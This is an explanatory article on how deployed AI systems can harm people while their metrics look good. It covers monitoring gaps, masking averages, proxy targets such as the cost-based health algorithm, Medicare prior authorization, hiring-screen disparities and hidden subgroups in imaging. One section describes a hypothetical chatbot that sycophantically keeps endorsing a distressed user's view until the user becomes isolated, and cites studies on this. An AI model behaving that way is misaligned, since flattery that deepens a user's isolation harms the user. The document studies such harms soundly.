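# Hidden Harms of AI Systems That Appear to Work Well

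## Harm that leaves the performance figures intact

Organisations use AI systems to rank patients by risk, screen job applicants, set shift schedules and answer customers' questions. They judge these systems mostly by accuracy, speed and cost per case. Metric-masked harm is harm to people that continues while the figures used to judge the system stay good or improve. It may fall on one group, as when a system makes far more mistakes about a minority than about everyone else, or it may be a kind of harm that none of the figures measure. In both cases the operator has no prompt to investigate, so the harm can continue for years.

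Unlike the AI failures that make the news, metric-masked harm can occur without a breakdown, a striking event or bad intent. When a service crashes, engineers get an alert within minutes. A fatal accident with a self-driving car leaves a wreck and brings investigators. Deliberate misuse, such as fraud with a cloned voice, has a culprit someone can try to stop.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) sorts cases from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reported harms, by how the harm came about. One of its six categories, "integration harm", covers systems that do what their makers intended but still hurt people because of the setting in which they are used. Starbucks used software to match staff shifts to predicted store traffic, and workers got constantly changing schedules, often at short notice, and weekly hours that varied widely. In Chicago, a system that listens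 for gunfire roughly doubled the number of police dispatches for gunfire, to about 70 a day, and officers then took longer to reach people who had called the emergency line. The system would still have appeared to work well if judged by the number of gunfire alerts answered.

Metric-masked harm is a wider category than Hoffmann's because it also includes plain errors that go undetected. An Arkansas algorithm that allotted home care hours to disabled people miscalculated the hours for more than 19% of them. Neither the agency nor the vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

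*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title phrase for a failure during which every measure in use gives the same readings as it would if the system were working. Bajaj separates cases where a suitable measure exists but nobody installed it from cases where no available signal could reveal the problem. Of 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53% came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual check. That figure calls for caution because the sample is small, Bajaj did the coding, and some of the failure classes count as silent by definition. Bajaj also treats the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software as an AI system, which stretches the term.

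### What operators watch

Monitoring means continuously measuring a system in use and sending alerts when a figure crosses a set limit. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic papers, tool websites and other sources on how monitoring works in practice. Most of what it describes falls into four categories.

Service health metrics, which come from ordinary software engineering, measure whether the system is running, how fast it responds, and how many requests end in a software error. A model can score perfectly on all of these while wrongly rejecting applicants.

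Software can also monitor changes in the input data by measuring how much the data now arriving differs from a reference set, often the model's training data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, an earlier review by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), distinguishes this "data drift", such as loan applicants getting younger, from "concept drift", a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, such as income becoming a weaker predictor of repayment. Data drift is popular with engineers because they can measure it without knowing whether any prediction was right. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about harm, since inputs can shift harmlessly and a system can treat people badly even when its inputs stay the same.

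Most people think of performance as accuracy, which can be measured only once outcomes are known. A lender, for example, doesn't learn whether a borrower defaults until months or years after the lending decision. Fifteen of the sources in the 2026 review report that outcomes become known late, never become known, or can no longer be observed because someone acted on the prediction. Operators then use substitute measures.

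Business results, such as costs, sales and cases handled, are the last of the four. They come closest to what managers care about, but a harm can leave them unchanged or even improve them. The Starbucks software, for example, cut labour costs partly by shifting uncertainty onto the staff.

Naveed and colleagues' review of 94 sources found that fairness and bias were monitored far less often than service performance, input drift, safety and prediction drift, the most commonly monitored properties. Few sources included searches for problems within subgroups, and none covered a whole system from incoming data to effects on users. Seventeen sources address at least part of the gap, for example with fairness measures or breakdowns by demographic group, but the review lists practitioners' adoption of these tools as an open problem, alongside long-term harm and "structural exclusion". Because 39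 of the sources are vendors' websites, these counts are better evidence of what is being sold and studied than of what a given hospital or bank does.

Official guidance has not settled the matter either. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It proposes a wider list of things to monitor, from security and legal compliance to whether a system promotes human flourishing. It also describes best practices and validated methods as still at an early stage, and there is no agreed measure of flourishing.

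To set up an alert, someone picks a figure, such as the share of decisions that turn out wrong, a baseline, usually the figure's value in a period when the system ran well, and a limit. Software recomputes the figure every hour or every week and sends a message if it has crossed the limit. If the baseline error rate is 5% and the limit is 6%, a rise to 5.9% triggers no alert. A tighter limit would catch smaller changes, but random variation would also set it off, and engineers who get a lot of false alarms learn to ignore them. In the 2026 review, detection and alerting are mostly automatic, but people choose the figures largely by hand, so an alert can fire only on something that somebody thought to measure.

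The error rate in that example also combines two kinds of mistake. A false positive wrongly flags someone, as when a fraud detector freezes an honest customer's account. A false negative misses someone who should have been flagged, such as a sick patient whom a hospital's risk model leaves off the list for early review. Many systems give each person a score and act on everyone above a cut-off, so lowering the cut-off reduces false negatives but increases false positives. A bank's error rate could stay at 5% all year while its mistakes shifted from missed fraud to frozen accounts, which would move the harm from the bank to its customers.

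### How an average improves while a group loses

A hypothetical system makes decisions about 10,000 people, 9,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. It gets 5% of the decisions wrong in each group. The operator then installs an update.

| | People | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 450 (5%) | 360 (4%) |
| Group B | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 120 (12%) |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 480 (4.8%) |

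On a dashboard with one error rate, the update is an improvement. For group B, mistakes have more than doubled.

This happens because the overall error rate is 0.9 times A's rate plus 0.1 times B's, so each percentage point drop in A's rate can cancel a nine-point rise in B's. With A at 4%, B's rate could climb to 14% before the overall rate returned to its starting level, and to 24% before it reached the 6% alert limit. The same limit on B's own rate would have triggered an alert at once. Reporting results separately for each group, job or place instead of as one average is called disaggregation.

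The improvement is real in that twenty fewer people suffer a mistake, and someone who counts all mistakes equally could prefer the update. But the single figure doesn't show that there is a tradeoff, or that there are better options. Using the new version for group A and the old one for group B would produce 410 errors, fewer than using either version for everyone. Often, though, the operator doesn't know who belongs to which group or can't lawfully treat the groups differently.

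Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, found much the same pattern in hospital records. They used 78,475 emergency department visits to train models that predict, three hours after arrival, which patients the hospital will admit. Each model put the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk on an alert list. One version was retrained on the old inputs, such as vital signs. The other also received laboratory results, which were available by then for 83% of visits.

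The version with laboratory results put 38.4% of all admitted patients on its list, against 35.9% for the ordinary retraining. Other quality figures also improved, with a larger share of alerts correct and the predicted risks of untested patients closer on average to the true ones. But among admitted patients who had no laboratory results yet, it caught 4.2% instead of 18.8%. In a typical test set, that meant about 38 such visits on the list instead of 167. The model had learned, correctly, that patients with no tests ordered are usually less ill, so it ranked these patients lower, including the exceptions.

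For each untested patient who dropped off, the new list gained about three admitted patients who did have results, so this is again a trade-off. The loss was also largely avoidable. When Siddappa and colleagues set separate alert thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results, the catch rate for untested patients returned to 18.7% and the overall rate stayed at 38.1%. The catch rate for Black patients without results was still somewhat lower than under ordinary retraining (11.7% against 14.2%). The main loss and the remedy both reappeared in records from a second hospital. These results come from simulations on past records, so they show which patients would have dropped off the list but not whether anyone would have been harmed as a result.

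The losing group was distinguished by missing data, so a routine breakdown by race or sex would not have isolated it. Disaggregation helps only if someone picks the right groups and there are enough cases. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) examined 2,000 audits of whether updates had changed the gap between groups, with 1,250 observations per reporting period. At best, 376 audits reached a correct firm conclusion and 43 reached a wrong one. Of those 43, 13 found a narrowing of the gap that had not happened. Slow changes in a small group are even harder to detect.

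### Why gradual harm is hard to see

The update in the worked example does its damage in one step, on a known date, but other harms build up over months of use. The position paper *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, October 2026) gives three reasons why people overlook these harms: salience, attribution and measurement.

The main example is a person who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. In each reply, the chatbot acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. Over many sessions it keeps endorsing the same interpretation, and the person finds it harder to consider any other and could slowly become isolated.

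This harm is hard to notice because every answer looks kind. A reviewer can copy a dangerous answer and show it to colleagues, but a gradual loss of interest in other people's views does not appear in any single answer. The cause is also hard to establish, because the chatbot may have contributed to the person's isolation, the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both. The fact that the two happened together does not show which. The harm is also difficult to measure. A test of single answers has a clear target and a repeatable score, whereas researchers studying someone's social life have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a length of follow-up. People also differ, so an average over all users can hide a subgroup who are worse off, and careless subgroup analysis can find harms that do not exist.

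Most of this is argument. Li and colleagues say that their scenario is an illustration, and they do not measure how much attention safety work gives to gradual harm compared with catastrophe. The evidence they cite is more limited, and its findings are mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues reported that three weeks of repeated interaction with a sycophantic (overly agreeable) chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. Fang and colleagues ran a four-week randomised trial of chatbot use and found no significant effect of the conditions they assigned. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they were not assigned to heavier use, so the same attribution problem applies. De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

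The salience point has some independent support. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failures. When they substituted replies from three newer models, failures became much rarer, but the vast majority of those that remained were still invisible. The study covers failures within single conversations rather than harms that accumulate, so it is only indirect evidence about the isolated user. The measurement point is better supported, because the arithmetic in the 10,000-person example shows that an average can conceal a loss. The account explains well why gradual harm would escape notice, but it does not establish how much of it there is.

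An AI system can cause harm that its performance figures don't show. It can accurately predict the wrong thing, and totals and averages can hide who is harmed. Some mistakes are never recorded, and there is no metric for some harms, such as loss of dignity. Predictions can also affect the data that operators later use to check them. Alerts miss slow changes in small groups, and complaints and incident reports seldom reveal the pattern.

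## Systems that predict the wrong thing accurately

Few organisations can directly record whether someone needs extra care or would do a job well, so developers train AI systems to predict something already on record instead. This measurable substitute for what people care about is called a proxy target. Developers often use past hiring decisions as a proxy for an applicant's future success, and arrests as a proxy for crimes committed.

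A hospital wants to find the patients who most need help, but its records contain bills, which are not the same as need. Developers train a model to predict the bills, then test it by comparing its predictions with later bills. Any gap between bills and need affects both the predictions and the bills used to check them, so the test doesn't reveal the gap or the harm it causes.

Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives far from a clinic and has $6,000 in medical bills a year, while the other has $8,000. A model that predicts these bills perfectly would rank the second patient as needier. More data or a better model would not help, because the predictions are already correct.

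*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes the UK Department for Work and Pensions' attempt to detect welfare fraud with an algorithm. Fraud depends on a claimant's intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used any inaccuracy in a claim as a proxy. This grouped honest mistakes with deliberate deception. Independent investigations later found that the algorithm's errors varied systematically with characteristics such as age and disability. Testing the algorithm against the same record of inaccuracies could not have shown whether it was detecting fraud or honest mistakes.

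### The health-cost algorithm

The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (*Science*). They could see its inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted, and could link them to patients' medical records, which outside researchers can rarely do.

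The study's main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, but not their race, to produce a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. For those above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctor to consider enrolling them. The score was meant to reflect health needs, but the algorithm predicted total medical spending.

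The researchers compared the scores with each patient's number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and white patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was also 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a blood test that reflects sugar levels over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated from earlier trials and long-term studies that gaps of this size imply differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

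The cost figures gave no hint of this. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year on average and white patients $34,059. At the median score the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average result whichever group they belong to. With R for the score, C for cost and H for the number of chronic conditions, the study found roughly

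E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, white], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white].

The algorithm was therefore fair to Black patients when judged by costs, but not when judged by illness. Comparing selection rates alone would have been even more reassuring, because Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off. Given how ill they were, that share should have been much higher.

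A gap in spending connects the two results. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Less of the money went on inpatient surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Drawing on earlier research, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two kinds of cause. Poverty makes it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, even with insurance, and Black patients have more reason to distrust doctors and sometimes get worse treatment from them. Because of this gap, a model that predicts costs accurately has to underestimate how ill Black patients are.

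To measure how far the algorithm underrated Black patients, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced white patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second number comes from a simulation that used the conditions patients turned out to have, which no algorithm can know in advance. It shows how large the gap was, and a working system with a better target would probably close less of it. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) instead presents the number as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

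### Changing the target

To test what a better target could achieve, Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. The first predicted total cost, the second the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in its top 3%.

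| Model's target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted its own target better than the other two did. A developer who compared them by the costs they captured would choose the cost model and have a good figure to justify it, while one who compared them by illness would choose the third. The three models differ only modestly in what they capture, but the Black share nearly doubles from the first to the third.

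Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from those with similar scores would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black, and by the paper's test that difference could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the data, inputs or training method. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They tested the new target on stored records, and the paper describes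 changing the product itself only as a goal.

The fix needed people who understood both medicine and the quirks of billing data, but no new statistical technique. It may not need much data either. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used a tool called AEquity to choose among the same three targets: total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. A sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available records, was enough to identify the least distorted target. A developer could run a check of that size before building anything.

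### After 2019

The algorithm was Impact Pro, sold by the health services company Optum. According to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*, Optum was working with the researchers to correct the problem. It also called their conclusions "misleading", as Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, because health systems use many kinds of information besides cost to select patients. The enrolment figures weaken that defence, because doctors at the hospital in the study had other information and it made hardly any difference to the racial make-up of the programme.

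New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Milliman, another seller of risk models, tested two of its own Medicare models in 2020 using the study's definition of bias and found no sign of it. This may be because those models use diagnoses, but the test was not independent.

California's *Welfare and Institutions Code* requires risk algorithms in Medi-Cal, the state's public health insurance for people on low incomes, to consider factors beyond past cost and use. One of these is "disease burden relative to utilization", meaning how ill people are compared with how much care they use. The state's Department of Health Care Services has since built its own algorithm, which it describes in the *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026).

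Every month the Californian algorithm sorts members into low, medium-rising and high risk. Separate models predict bad health events, social risk and underuse of care. The underuse models flag people who, for example, have had no follow-up after an emergency visit, or have a mental health diagnosis but no recent prescription refill. A cost model would tend to rate these people as low risk because they use so little care. Among adults, predicted underuse is now a major reason for a high-risk rating.

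The new algorithm still misses most of the people it is meant to identify. The adult high-risk tier catches 23% of members who go on to have one of the predicted outcomes, partly because the state wanted no more than about 10% of members in that tier. The models use only insurance claims and eligibility records. DHCS compared performance by race, ethnicity, language, age and sex, and reports that the adult and child versions each met its equity standard in all but one subgroup. As of August 2026, the state had not decided how health plans would have to use the algorithm. Plans must run their own risk assessments, and many have relied on proprietary tools. DHCS still lists a focus on cost and past use of care among the weaknesses of existing approaches.

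### Money saved and cases closed

Efficiency figures can be proxy targets too, whether a model predicts them or a manager pays people to improve them. A benefits office's count of closed cases can include both applicants it helped and applicants who gave up. An insurer that refuses a treatment saves the same amount whether the treatment was useless or badly needed.

A current example is WISeR, a pilot in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. Since January 2026, patients in six states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen kinds of procedure, including steroid injections for back pain. Technology companies review the requests, and the government invited them to use AI. The companies receive a share of the "averted expenses", calculated from requests that did not lead to a paid claim, as Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare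 Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*.

The goal is to cut wasteful care, but the payment rewards cutting any care. Medicare's administrators saw the danger and added safeguards. A human clinician must review every denial, a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and poor quality scores reduce its pay. But the appeal rule doesn't protect patients who don't appeal.

*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA*, which covered the pilot's first six months. Compared with other states, steroid injections into the spine fell by about 15% and other targeted procedures by about 20%. Procedures outside the programme did not change significantly. The data covered patients with other insurance as well as those on Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients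 may have been steeper.

This looks like success on the measure that determines the companies' pay. It may also be good for many patients, because all the targeted services are considered low-value care. But some patients do benefit from these services, and a count of procedures cannot show whether those patients still received them.

The evidence on patients is much thinner. Between January and March, the government sent letters to four of the six companies about problems such as backlogs and missing decision letters. One company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, though it was supposed to decide within three. Another got a letter about "denial patterns that raise questions". Hanson points out that the letters are not proof that anyone lost necessary care. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for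 procedures that patients used to complete in about two weeks.

*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of government records as showing widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. Cohen's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, is a critic of the programme and sued to get the records. The reports of harm do not show how often patients were harmed. Finding out whether patients gained or lost would require tracking outcomes such as pain and mobility, which the payment formula leaves out.

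Ragnedda and Ruiu note that a system may cut an agency's administrative spending by leaving applicants or patients with the delays, paperwork and appeals. They want auditors to count those burdens as part of the system's performance, since an audit based on the institution's objective would miss them.

### Is every target a proxy?

This criticism could be made of any measure. The count of chronic conditions, for example, is also a proxy, because it depends on diagnoses, which people get by seeing doctors. In the 2019 sample, Black patients averaged 4.3 outpatient visits a year and white patients 4.9, although the Black patients were sicker, so the records probably missed some of their illnesses. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) concedes that measurement bias is inevitable, but argues that it matters most when it skews the target against a vulnerable group.

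No target is perfect, but some are much worse than others, and it is often possible to find out which. A first step is to check the direction of the error. If doctors missed more illness among Black patients, the true gap at a given score was wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8, so missed diagnoses cannot explain the finding. They do weaken the remedy, because a model trained on diagnoses would still underrate people with undiagnosed illnesses.

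Developers can also check a proxy against measures that go wrong for different reasons. A blood pressure reading does not depend on what an insurer paid or on whether a doctor entered a diagnosis. In the 2019 study, measures of diabetes, blood pressure, kidney failure, cholesterol and anaemia all showed that Black patients were less healthy than white patients with the same score. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* recommends a "proxy audit" of what the target measures, and for whom, before a system goes into use. It argues that comparing groups on linked claims and clinical data would have exposed the problem with using cost as a proxy.

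Coston proposes a formal test for cases where nobody can observe the true target. The tester lists one or more acceptable proxies and one outcome that the system should not predict, such as race. For each outcome separately, the tester rescales the system's scores into probabilities and calculates the prediction error for each person. The system passes if its errors on the forbidden outcome are reliably larger than its errors on the acceptable ones. Any other result is inconclusive, because the system may be tracking the forbidden outcome or the sample may be too small to tell.

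Coston tried the test on a model that uses admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students will get above-median marks in their first year. The acceptable proxies were first-year marks, overall marks and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but not for race.

The race result is weaker than it looks, because 93% of the students in the data were white. Guessing a 93% chance of being white for everyone gives an average squared error of about 0.065, while guessing a 50% chance of above-median marks gives 0.25. Even a score that carried no information about race would therefore seem to predict race better than it predicted marks, and the rescaling does not remove that difference. The simple correlations are more informative, because the model's scores had a correlation of 0.39 with race and 0.22 to 0.29 with the three measures of success.

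Comparing proxies works less well when they all come from the same source. Someone who is ill but has not seen a doctor for years has low medical bills and no recent diagnoses or blood tests, so they look healthy on every measure in an insurer's database. A household health survey might detect the illness, but another measure from the claims data would not.

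## Totals and averages that hide who loses

Even when a system predicts the right thing, someone has to decide which people and which decisions to count together. A total that covers too many different decisions hides losses in one place behind gains elsewhere, while one that covers too few leaves out what happens to a person who faces the same kind of decision repeatedly. Both problems are well documented in hiring software.

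### The four-fifths rule

US regulators compare groups of job applicants by selection rate, the share of a group that passes a stage of hiring. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If an employer selects 50% of one group and 35% of another, the second group's ratio is 0.7. Regulators may look more closely when a ratio falls below 0.8 and the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

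The usual check for luck is a z-test. With s₁ and s₂ for the higher and lower selection rates, n₁ and n₂ for the numbers of applicants, and p for the selection rate of the two groups combined,

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The denominator estimates how much the two rates would typically differ by chance if both groups were equally likely to be selected. Chance alone produces a z of 1.96 or more, in either direction, about 5% of the time. A job shows "adverse impact" on a group if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. The second condition matters most for jobs with few applicants. An employer that selects 14 of 20 applicants from one group and 10 of 20 from another has a ratio of 0.71 but a z of only 1.3.

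Suppose two jobs each draw 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 700 (70%) | 500 (50%) | 0.71, for white applicants |
| Job 2 | 300 (30%) | 500 (50%) | 0.60, for Black applicants |
| Both jobs | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths test, with a z of about 9.1, but in opposite directions. Pooled, they look perfectly even.

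The pooled figure is accurate, but people apply for specific jobs, so a high selection rate at Job 1 does not help a Black applicant who wants Job 2. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of research from the university's AI institute, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work but rarely for finance.

### The pymetrics study

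Outsiders can rarely check whether this happens, because employers and software vendors keep their decisions private. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for employers. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Under its agreement with the researchers, pymetrics could have confidential information removed from the paper but could not veto the findings.

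Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in the average position 58.2% of applicants did. Bommasani and colleagues treat the others as rejected, because a position drew about 2,400 applications on average and a hiring manager was unlikely to look at applications without a recommendation.

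Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a pooled analysis that also passed. But US guidelines call for testing each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the test for every position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

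| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications sent to the corrected positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 | 82 | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 | 47 | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 | 6 | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 | 4 | 0.82% |

The correction is needed because hundreds of tests will produce some significant results by chance. It tightens the threshold so that, on average, no more than 5% of the flagged positions should be false alarms. The uncorrected count is still useful because a regulator investigating one employer has no reason to adjust for tests run on the others.

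Even on the stricter count, therefore, more than a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact on Black applicants. Stanford HAI's summary gives this figure as a share of applicants, but the share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was higher, at 30.70%. Only 10.6% of the tested positions were flagged. They account for so many applications partly because a gap is easier to confirm in a position with many applicants. If the models had recommended everyone in the flagged positions at the rate of the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

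In the real data, pooling mostly diluted the gap by averaging positions that had a severe disparity with many that had little or none. Unlike in the two-job example, large gaps in opposite directions were not cancelling out, because hardly any positions showed adverse impact on white applicants.

Sorting positions by occupation didn't help much. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants narrowly passed at 0.81, yet 15 of the 48 positions failed before correction and eight failed after it. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation group where the occupation-level figures failed too.

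The results look worse when broken down by both race and sex. Black women sent 43.84% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Some of that increase comes from the method, because the highest selection rate tends to rise with the number of groups. But a breakdown by sex alone would have given no warning, since women sent just 0.56% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on women.

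The company had aimed to remove such gaps from every model before release, and outside researchers it funded had confirmed that the seven models they inspected were trained under that constraint. The study does not explain why gaps appeared anyway, but the applicants for a given job may have differed from the people on whom pymetrics had tested the model.

Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well, or whom the employers hired. Their data come from one vendor with an unusual, game-based method, and most applicants did not report their race. The finding about pooling is better supported, because the same recommendations passed the test in aggregate but failed it in 82 positions. It also matters in practice because official guidance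 on New York City's audit law appears to let vendors merge data from several employers.

### Rejected by every employer

Figures for each position also hide people who are rejected everywhere they apply, because they contain only one decision about each applicant. Of the people in the pymetrics data who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. Each employer would have seen only its own selection rate, which could be normal.

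Some people would be rejected ten times in a row by chance, but fewer than 4%. If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, and the decisions were unrelated, the chance of ten rejections would be 0.418 to the tenth power, or about one in 6,000. This estimate is rough because rejection rates differ between positions. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline from the rejection rates of the particular positions each person applied to. The share of people rejected by every position was higher than this baseline at every number of applications they examined.

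Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so 4% is about 20 people. The evidence is stronger for shorter job searches. Among the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% were turned down by all four, whereas the rough calculation gives 3%.

The decisions were related because pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days. Somebody who played badly one afternoon took the same results to every client they applied to in that time. Most models were different, but they used much the same information. Also, 42 models served more than one employer, and an applicant who was scored twice by the same model was certain to get the same score.

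To test whether these people were weak candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models. Each of the 939 people with usable results was recommended by at least 52 models, so none of them was unsuitable for everything, at least by pymetrics' standards. But people apply for only some jobs. When the researchers limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones that had already assessed them, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been unrelated.

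Bommasani and colleagues also compared their results with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected by every company about as often as they would be if the companies' decisions were unrelated. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the pattern they found may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be equally appealing, which left no strong and weak candidates for the companies to agree about. Real applicants vary, so independent employers with good judgment would agree about some of them. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well people would have done the jobs, so they cannot distinguish justified agreement from a shared mistake.

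It does establish that employers cannot see the outcome in their own records. To detect it, an auditor would have to follow individuals from one employer to another, and in this case only the vendor had the data to do that.

### Subgroups that nobody labelled

In medical imaging, the patients for whom a system works badly may share a feature that, unlike a job title, no one has recorded. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) described how a single diagnosis can contain several visually distinct kinds of case, some of which a model may handle badly.

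Researchers tested a model that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. They judged it by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.87. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled the drains and measured the two kinds of case separately. The AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without.

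In the test set, 80% of the images of collapsed lungs showed a chest drain, so the model could score well by recognising the tube in patients who were already being treated. It was weakest on untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal. A hospital that bought the model because of its overall score would have got the least help with these untreated patients, whose need for a diagnosis was greatest.

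Totals can also hide failures on rare and subtle cases when the image contains no misleading object. A hip fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which a busy doctor is also most likely to miss. Only 38 of the 643 fractures in the test were subtle, too few to lower the overall rate much.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such subgroups. Experts can label finer categories in advance, but this works only for the categories they think of. They can also study the model's errors, as the radiologist did, but they may not notice a rare pattern. The third way is to have software group images that the model treats as similar and compare error rates between the groups. This third method worked fairly well on the chest X-rays, where 17% of the collapsed lungs in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in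 the low-error group. It found little on a set of bone and joint X-rays.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the standard check, which divides cases by recorded attributes, cannot detect failures caused by image features missing from the clinical record. It adds that automatic grouping may miss these failures too. Developers train networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a machine took the image, so the network's internal representation may no longer contain the detail that would separate the failures. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that most training methods for protecting weak subgroups assume that someone already knows, or can approximate, the subgroups.

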